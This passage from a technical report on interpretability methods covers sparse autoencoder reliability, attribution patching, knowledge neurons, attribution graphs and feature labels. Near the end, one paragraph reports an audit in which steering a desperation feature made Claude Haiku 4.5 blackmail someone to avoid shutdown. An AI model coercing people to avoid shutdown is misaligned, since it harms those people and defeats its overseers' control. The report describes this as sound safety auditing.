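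More training data may not solve absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 500 million activations, and those trained on less data often had less absorption.

### Different latents from different random starts

We would like an SAE to learn the same latents each time we train it from different random starting weights, but Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half stay the same.

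Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents reappear when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents and a different random start. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

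The unstable latents were active less often, and their labels more often described surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing a given number of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because the unstable ones are active less often. With longer training, the share of latents that were unstable levelled off at about 8%.

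Although the individual directions of unstable latents changed from run to run, together they occupied much the same region of activation space, so these latents are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the plane reliably, but a given latent in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The weekday circle shows why this might happen in a real model, since many different sets of directions can cover the same plane.

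Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's latents will reappear in another run. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million, reconstruction was already fairly close, but only 2% of latents had a strict match in the larger run. With 50 million, 29% did. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between runs with the similarity between sets of random directions. With limited compute, training could look finished judging by reconstruction, even though the runs were barely more alike than the random sets.

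### Known features that SAEs fail to find

Two runs can agree and both be wrong, so training SAEs on data with known features is a stronger test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations by adding up known directions that occurred independently. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, with settings that matched how the data had been made.

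In a test where some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The TopK SAE recovered 43%. A few common features can account for a lot of the variance. But rarity does not explain all the failures, because the same three SAEs recovered almost no features even when every feature was equally common, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

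TopK also did best on a more realistic artificial dataset with correlated features. Korznikov and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent direction, then averaged the results. TopK scored 0.64 or 0.83, depending on how many latents could be active, and the other SAEs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. But on activations from a real model, TopK had no such advantage over the random baselines described next, so they attribute its success to the simplified data.

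The size of the failure depends on the set-up. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five kinds on data from the same artificial model. Each SAE had 4,096 latents to represent the model's 16,384 features. For almost all of the SAEs, the average cosine similarity between latents and the true features they were paired with was between 0.56 and 0.79, which is far above chance but far from a perfect match. Both studies show that high explained variance doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

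### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns.

- In the frozen decoder version, the latents' directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder version, random weights determine when each latent is active, and only the decoder learns.
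- In the soft-frozen version, each latent's direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting point has to stay at or above 0.8.

They scored the SAEs on several tests. For single-latent probing, they chose the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a property, such as positive sentiment, and used it to classify new texts. For causal editing, they replaced some of a token's latent values with those from another token. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language Parisians speak.

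The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated labelling, and the trained one scored 0.90. Some labels for partly random SAEs were quite abstract, such as "words for kindness and other positive traits".

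These scores are uncomfortably close, but the paper's abstract makes them look closer than they are. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline was best on all of them. Across two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds, and it can learn quite a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The cosine expected by chance in a stream of 2,304 dimensions is only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature's direction would almost never lie within reach of any latent, but their calculation is about reaching that direction exactly.

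A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the highest possible cosine with the target to 0.31. Under this limit, the probing score fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. The central criticism still holds, because SAEs with little freedom to learn directions still score respectably. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given property by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues concluded in an early version of their abstract that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the discussion section of the November 2026 revision, they call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method.

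### SAEs trained on random transformers

Researchers can also randomize the language model's weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had applied a similar test to saliency maps.

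Labels for latents from random models often scored about as well as those from trained models. The gap was smaller in larger models. Scores fell to chance only when a token got a new random embedding each time it occurred.

That last control suggests that the structure an SAE finds in a random transformer comes from the text. A random transformer still gives " hate" a fairly consistent activation wherever it occurs, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word and a labelling model can describe it correctly. In general, if an input is the sum of a few directions from a large set, multiplying it by a random matrix preserves that structure, giving a sum of a few new directions.

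Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the label scores did not show. Latents from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while most latents in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite an earlier study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

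According to a comment in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the result but attributed part of the effect to the labelling procedure. This fits the paper's conclusion, since its experiments tested the scores as much as the SAEs.

### Benchmarks that reward the wrong SAEs

Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, and concluded that two of its tests should not be used to compare SAEs. One of them, spurious correlation removal, measures how well a researcher can remove a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, by deleting the latents associated with it. On artificial data, an ideal SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 500 latents instead of 10, SAEs with better directions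 tended to score worse.

The other metric that failed was targeted probe perturbation, which deletes the latents linked to one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. When it deleted 50 or more latents, every SAE's score fell during training.

Single-latent probing ranked the artificial SAEs reasonably well, but it was noisy. Chanin ran the tests repeatedly on the same SAE and found that two individual scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in Korznikov and colleagues' results is smaller, although they averaged three training runs, which reduces the noise. Their result is therefore weak evidence either that the random baseline is as good as a trained SAE or that training helped.

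A version of the probing test with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable. With a single latent, a score difference of only 0.004 was enough to tell two SAEs apart. Even so, the test did not reliably separate SAEs that differed in one setting, so a small lead on these benchmarks is a poor reason to prefer one design over another.

### What SAEs find in trained models

The controls show that a latent can have a convincing label and belong to an SAE with good reconstruction even when the network is random or the SAE is partly random. So these two properties together don't establish that a latent is a feature of the model, although people often argue that they do. But other evidence does distinguish trained models from random ones.

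Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their stability test on a GPT-2 with random weights. The labels still scored well, but few latents reappeared from one SAE to the next, whereas a large group did in the trained GPT-2. Reappearance is therefore better evidence than a high-scoring label that a latent reflects something the model learned. It doesn't rule out splitting or absorption, because the sparsity penalty is the same in every run and can lead to the same misleading latent each time.

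SAE directions can also be useful even when they are inaccurate. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used them as the starting point for a slower method that alternates between improving the directions and recalculating the strengths. In a small test with known variables, a TopK SAE's directions started with a score of 0.87 for agreement with the true variables and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds. Random directions started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same score.

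An SAE is often the wrong tool for finding a property that we can already label, such as dislike. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which ordinary linear probes beat probes built on SAE latents, including when labelled examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. SAEs are more useful for finding candidate properties that nobody thought to label, which researchers can then test in other ways.

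## How is influence attributed to neurons and other internal units?

The gradient methods described so far divide the credit for an output among the input words. Backpropagation passes through every attention head and neuron on its way to the embeddings, so it also gives a gradient for each of them, and for SAE latents if a researcher inserts the SAE into the model. Researchers can check these gradients directly by overwriting any activation, running the later layers as usual, and measuring how the output changes.

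### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero or with its average over many texts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 at " movie" in "I hate the movie" and averages 2.5 on ordinary text, and each increase of 1 in its activation adds 2 to the logit of " negative". Zero ablation lowers the logit by 6, and mean ablation lowers it by 1. Zero ablation measures the neuron's whole contribution, while mean ablation measures only how far that contribution is from its average. Zero ablation can also put the later layers in a state that no real text produces.

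Activation patching instead takes the replacement value from a second text. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and on a reference prompt, and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt again, replacing one unit's activation with its value from the reference prompt. The unit's effect is the resulting change in some output, such as the difference between the logits of " negative" and " positive".

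This direction is called noising, and it tests which units break the behaviour when their activations are replaced. Denoising starts from the reference prompt and tests which clean activations restore the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the distinction. The two methods can give different results. Suppose two heads both copy the dislike from " hate", and either one is enough for the right answer. Noising one head changes nothing, so it looks unimportant, but denoising one head restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising either one breaks the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

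Patching requires a separate run of the model for every unit. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects at once with gradients. Let S(a) be the output as a function of one unit's activation a, and let a′ be the activation on the reference prompt. If S is close to a straight line between the two values, then

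S(a′) ≈ S(a) + (a′ − a) × (gradient of S at a)

Subtracting S(a) from both sides gives

effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) × gradient at the unit

When a unit's activation is a vector, such as an attention head's output, the product is a dot product. Two forward passes give the activations for every unit, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. If the new activation is zero, the formula becomes gradient times input with the sign reversed.

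We can try this on the attention head from the two-number model, to explain how much dislike the head writes. The clean prompt is "I hate the movie" and the reference is "I saw the movie". At " movie" in the clean prompt, " hate" again gets an attention score of 5 and a weight of 0.98, and the other tokens get a score of 0. The value the head copies from " hate" measures 5 along the dislike direction, and the other tokens have no dislike, so the head writes 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 units of dislike. Suppose " saw" has a value with no dislike and a key that gives it an attention score of 0.

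| What we replace at " hate" | Change | Gradient | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (dislike falls from 5 to 0) | −5 | 0.98 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Key (attention score falls from 5 to 0) | −5 | 0.097 | −0.49 | −3.65 |

The estimate for the value is exact, because the head's output is a weighted sum of the values. For the key, the estimate is less than a seventh of the true effect. Replacing the key lowers the weight on " hate" from 0.98 to 0.25, but at a weight of 0.98 the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient is tiny. Integrated gradients address this same saturation problem for inputs.

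### Correcting the estimate

Kramár and colleagues correct the estimate for keys and queries by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In our example, the weight on " hate" changes by −0.73, and each unit of weight adds 5 units of dislike, which gives the correct −3.65. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all the keys and queries in the model.

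Another correction, EAP-IG, explained in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), uses integrated gradients with the reference prompt as the baseline. It scores both units and edges, the connections through which one unit affects another. A third correction, in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), adds a term for the curvature of the output, which takes one more gradient-like computation. The paper finds that this term accounts for most of the error. In our deliberately extreme example, it would improve the estimate for the key only from −0.49 to −1.65, because the curve bends too much to be described accurately from a single point.

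The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. On GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error, and that each component's error tended to go in the same direction on different prompts. Patching a few components exactly can therefore remove much of the error.

Gradient-based estimates can also fail when a neuron's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and a moderately important neuron looks negligible. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates the estimates, and averages their absolute values. Blocking the layer responsible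 for the cancellation reveals the direct effect. The method needs one backward pass per layer.

They tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in for the clean prompt and the country Beijing is in for the reference prompt. Attribution patching found the units with the largest effects using less computation than any alternative they tried, and it was only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. They expect it to be less accurate for larger parts of the model, such as a whole layer, because replacing a larger part is a bigger change.

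They recommend using the estimates to choose the top-ranked units, then patching those units to measure their actual effects. This catches overrated units, but a unit whose estimate is too low never gets checked. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining units and calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

### Neurons that seemed to store facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made the best-known use of attribution on neurons in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, where they searched for neurons associated with particular facts. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each of the 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers at the position of the blank. The score is the integrated gradient of the correct answer's probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value, approximated with 20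 steps.

A high-scoring neuron might respond to a sentence's wording rather than to the fact it states. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* therefore repeated the search on about nine phrasings of each fact. For each phrasing, it selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, then kept those that most phrasings shared. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different kinds.

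Dai and colleagues then changed the activations of these neurons and compared the results with those from changing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activations.

| Intervention | Change in probability of the right answer, knowledge neurons | Same, highly active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Dai and colleagues' formula, as written, changes only one neuron at a time, so the integrated gradient equals the probability lost when that neuron is set to zero. They therefore chose neurons that lower the probability when zeroed, which is the same effect the test then found.

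A test on new text provides more independent evidence. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on web sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, compared with 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first part.

Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. For each knowledge neuron, they subtracted the old answer's embedding from the outgoing weights and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But random neurons are often barely active, so changing their outgoing weights has little effect on the output. Equally active neurons would have been a better control. The result shows that knowledge neurons are active when BERT is asked for the fact and can affect its answer, but it doesn't show that they held the old fact.

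### The same search applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar, using sentences like "Carl cures those horses", in which "those" is correct and "that" is not. In BERT, the search found the same neuron for every determiner-noun pair they tried with "these" or "those". It found another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". By the measures Dai and colleagues had used, these grammatical patterns were about as localised as facts, and in the same top layers.

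Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of "several" and "both", which were not used to find the neuron. Grammatical number could explain those drops, but the probability of "scattered" also fell, and that word is grammatical before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". It is just more common before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that such neurons hold "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

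The interventions also rarely changed BERT's choice. On the main test, BERT preferred the correct determiner in 100% of cases before the interventions and 94.8% afterwards, the largest drop on any of the four tests the paper reports. For facts, the paper cites earlier measurements in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

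They then examined ROME, a stronger editing method that changes MLP weights. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. A person who had learned a new fact would apply it in both directions and to synonyms.

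The low rate of changed answers doesn't by itself refute Dai and colleagues, since a model could store a fact in many neurons and lose only part of it when someone disables four. The "scattered" result is more damaging because attribution had found a neuron that affects the output but whose content differed from the property used to find it. The method returns its top few neurons for any set of prompts, whether they share a fact, a rule of grammar or a habit of wording.

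Researchers still use such methods. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) applies one to a model that handles images, and checks that disabling the neurons suppresses the target knowledge without removing other knowledge.

### Attribution graphs

A list of important neurons doesn't show how they work together. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) represents the steps between the prompt and the output as a graph of learned features.

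The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs activations at one place in the model, while a transcoder imitates an MLP block by predicting the block's output from its input. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. As in an SAE, a sparsity penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token.

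They then build a replacement model, in which the transcoder's features take the place of all the MLP neurons. For an 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens do not inflate the figure.)

Matching the original model half the time isn't good enough to explain a particular answer, so each prompt gets its own local version of the transcoder model. This version adds error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP blocks' output. It also fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values they had in the original model on that prompt. Together, these changes guarantee that its output on that prompt is identical to the original's.

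With those parts fixed, features affect one another only through weighted sums. The edge from a source feature to a target feature is

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

where the weight adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before its activation threshold. For example, suppose a feature that promotes the word "negative" receives input from a dislike feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4, a film feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1, and an error term worth 0.3. Its input is 2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8. We can trace the first two edges further back towards the prompt, but not the third, because error terms have no incoming edges.

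A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, with a 20% reduction in the share of the behaviour explained. They also group similar features by hand. In one graph, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features in it respond to forms of the word "digital", and the researchers group them because only the word's first letter matters for this completion.

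### Why a graph still needs testing

The graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the final digit and others handle the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the final digit. But when they reversed the features for the final digit 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

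Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers, because small differences between the two models accumulated.

Some steps can't appear in the graph. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, not that a head attended to it because it had followed "Aunt". The graph would also attribute no influence to the key in our worked example. Graphs also omit inactive features, although an answer can depend on something having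 switched a feature off. On a request with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error term.

Cross-layer features can also make a computation look simpler than it is. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for an analogy about capitals contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, which may also happen in the original model.

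According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, several other groups have built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the findings. One group, OpenMOSS, has since extended the graphs to include attention.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Ameisen and colleagues also tried neurons as units, setting the less active ones to zero, and found that transcoder features did much better. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They looked for small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, where a circuit is a set of units that reproduces a behaviour.

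Their main task was subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". They ranked units by attribution, kept the top ones as the circuit, and ablated the rest by setting them to their average activations. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 logits, the circuit prefers it by 3.6, and the fully ablated model has no preference. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9. They also ablated only the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

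Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the block, which this report calls neurons, and needed circuits about 100 times smaller. They think this is because these activations form a privileged basis.

With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. The difference disappeared with RelP, which treats attention weights, normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's non-linear function as constants when it computes the gradient. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients tested. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, out of more than 450,000 in the model at each token position.

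Arora and colleagues also repeated a case from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study to *Circuit Tracing*. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had used transcoder features to find both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama, attribution selected 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

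Analyses using two kinds of unit in two different models both found the intermediate step, which is good evidence for it. The evidence that neurons are as readable as learned features is weaker. People chose 23 neurons out of 257 because their descriptions made sense, and one neuron in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un".

A small circuit also doesn't require neurons with single meanings. The neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars would seem to detect only cats if we tested it only on pictures of cats. Similarly, a Llama neuron could be essential for choosing between "is" and "are" and still do several unrelated things on other text. The agreement result shows that an SAE or transcoder needs to beat properly measured neurons before we can credit it with making a circuit smaller. Neurons also avoid error terms, since they are parts of the original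 model.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reports circuits with neurons that match natural concepts, but making the weights sparser reduces the model's capability.

### How the comparison changes the answer

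Suppose the reference in the earlier patching example is "I love the movie" instead of "I saw the movie". The value for " love" is −5 along the dislike direction. If the head attends to opinion words, the key for " love" could well give an attention score of 5, the same as for " hate".

| Reference prompt | True effect of replacing the value | True effect of replacing the key |
|---|---|---|
| "I saw the movie" | −4.9 | −3.65 |
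| "I love the movie" | −9.8 | 0 |

Both rows are correct. The first shows what makes the sentence an expression of dislike instead of a neutral statement, and the key matters because the head has to find the opinion. The second shows what makes the opinion negative instead of positive, and the key plays no part in that. *How to think about activation patching* describes a model as a mass of circuits, many of which run on any given input. Patching reveals only the circuits that differ between the two prompts, so a unit that recognises English text, for example, would score zero with either reference.

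*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that a matching prompt to use as a reference is much harder to write for natural text or behaviour with several steps than for simple templates. Models trained to score answers are an easier case because their data already pair a preferred answer with a rejected one, and *reward-lens* (2026) describes patching between the two. A unit's activation can always be replaced with zero instead. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons were still smaller than those built from the alternatives when they computed attributions this way. But the scores then include everything a unit contributes, even effects unrelated to the choice of verb.

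The size of an attribution score also doesn't carry over from one kind of replacement to another. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this in a model of the fly's visual system, where the researchers could measure the effect of replacing each connection. Attribution ranked the important connections highly whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value from another input, but the sizes of the scores were only meaningful for the replacement the method had assumed.

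Even a finished circuit's measured faithfulness depends on these choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences like "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with the other person's name. The circuit's faithfulness changed when the researchers ablated connections instead of whole units. It was lower when they replaced activations with those from other prompts instead of with averages, and it rose with the number of prompts averaged.

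Researchers also have to decide whether to count only a unit's direct effect on the output or its effect through later layers as well. A neuron at the token " hate" has no direct effect on the prediction at the token " movie", because its output has to pass through an attention head first. Kramár and colleagues point out that direct effects are easy to compute for every unit but miss any unit that contributes only through others.

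## Does the model use the feature in the way its label suggests?

A unit's label usually comes from the passages that activate it most, so a label such as "dislike" describes what the unit responds to. People often also assume that the model uses the unit to determine whether a text expresses dislike, which is a separate claim.

- Dislike is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations.
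- A unit is responsive to dislike if it activates on texts that express dislike and stays inactive on others.
- The model uses the unit if its output depends on dislike through that unit, so that changing the unit changes the answer in the expected way.

A probe can recover a property that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers that process nested brackets. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so the next closing bracket after "( [" has to be "]". Probes could recover the most recent open bracket, the depth of nesting, and a measure of distance. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when the researchers blocked attention to the most recent open bracket.

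Conversely, activations can affect a model's output even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching activations at the positions that showed objects changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from those positions, but patching them no longer changed the prediction.

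Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for truth in the chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to answer incorrectly when asked if factual statements were true or false. They then ranked SAE latents by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's weights, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 latents, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

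Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe ranking ignores how active a latent is, and removing a barely active latent changes very little, which may explain part of the gap. When they also took activation into account, removing 16 latents chosen for the probe changed 17.6% of answers.

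### Two features for "green"

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describe two features that look alike but have different effects. The researchers asked a model, "What is the color of grass?" and found several active transcoder features related to green. Two of them, A and B, were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both were most active on passages about the colour green in code, and the tokens they promoted most were all related to green. Inhibiting B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting A didn't change it.

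To explain the difference, the researchers looked at the later features that A and B feed into. They combined each weight between two features with statistics on how the features are active together, because a large weight has little practical effect if the two are rarely active at the same time. In a simplified version, a weight of 0.6 between features that are active together on 1% of tokens would count as 0.006, and a weight of 0.3 between features that are active together on 40% of tokens would count as 0.12.

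In this ranking, A's strongest connections were to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in web pages. One of these features predicts the next digits of a code. B was connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". Because of A's connections, the researchers tested it by asking the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The model therefore uses A as a feature for green, but for a different task from the one its passages might suggest.

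They then checked whether downstream connections help in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score is the normalised rank,

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

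so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top passages and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average position of 2.8, and 0.355 corresponds to 2.4. Guessing would give an average of 3, so the usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, and the connections helped a little. There were only ten groups, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the improvement. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

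The same problem matters when researchers audit a model for dangerous behaviour. The team tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. When the researchers increased the features' activations, only one feature made the model blackmail the person. That feature was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features about discussing desperation.

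### A "coffee" feature that responds to coffins

The label for the green features was correct but incomplete, but a label can also be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tests public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B whose latents were labelled automatically. One latent in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it is active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Given the text "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", the model normally continued with "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the latent, it wrote about a "casket" instead.

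This latent's label is wrong, but what it responds to matches what it does, since both involve the letters "coff". A latent labelled for Morocco similarly responds to "mor" in words like "morsel" and "morals". Another latent, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, is inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".

Latents with the same label can also behave differently. Three latents in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they were active on different parts of a passage about coffee, and steering with them had different effects. Five latents in layer 18 had slightly different coffee-related labels. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for a label about cafés, but the latents did not respond most strongly to the terms chosen for their own labels.

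Other latents passed both kinds of test. A coffee latent was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Steering with a latent for regret and sadness made the model continue cheerful openings sadly. The study presents selected examples, so it shows that these errors are easy to find but not how common they are.

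It also shows that the strength of steering can change the conclusion. Steering with a tennis latent at a coefficient of 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer. At 2, it became tennis. Someone who tried only the first setting might have decided the label was wrong. Steering with a latent about coffee and health produced text about coffee at a coefficient of 5, but text that began with tea at 6.

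### The same feature can have different effects

A latent may not push the output in a consistent direction, even if its label is correct and the model uses it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues removed the same latent in many contexts where it was active and recorded how every token's logit changed (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026). If the latent always had the same effect, the vectors of logit changes would point in about the same direction in every context.

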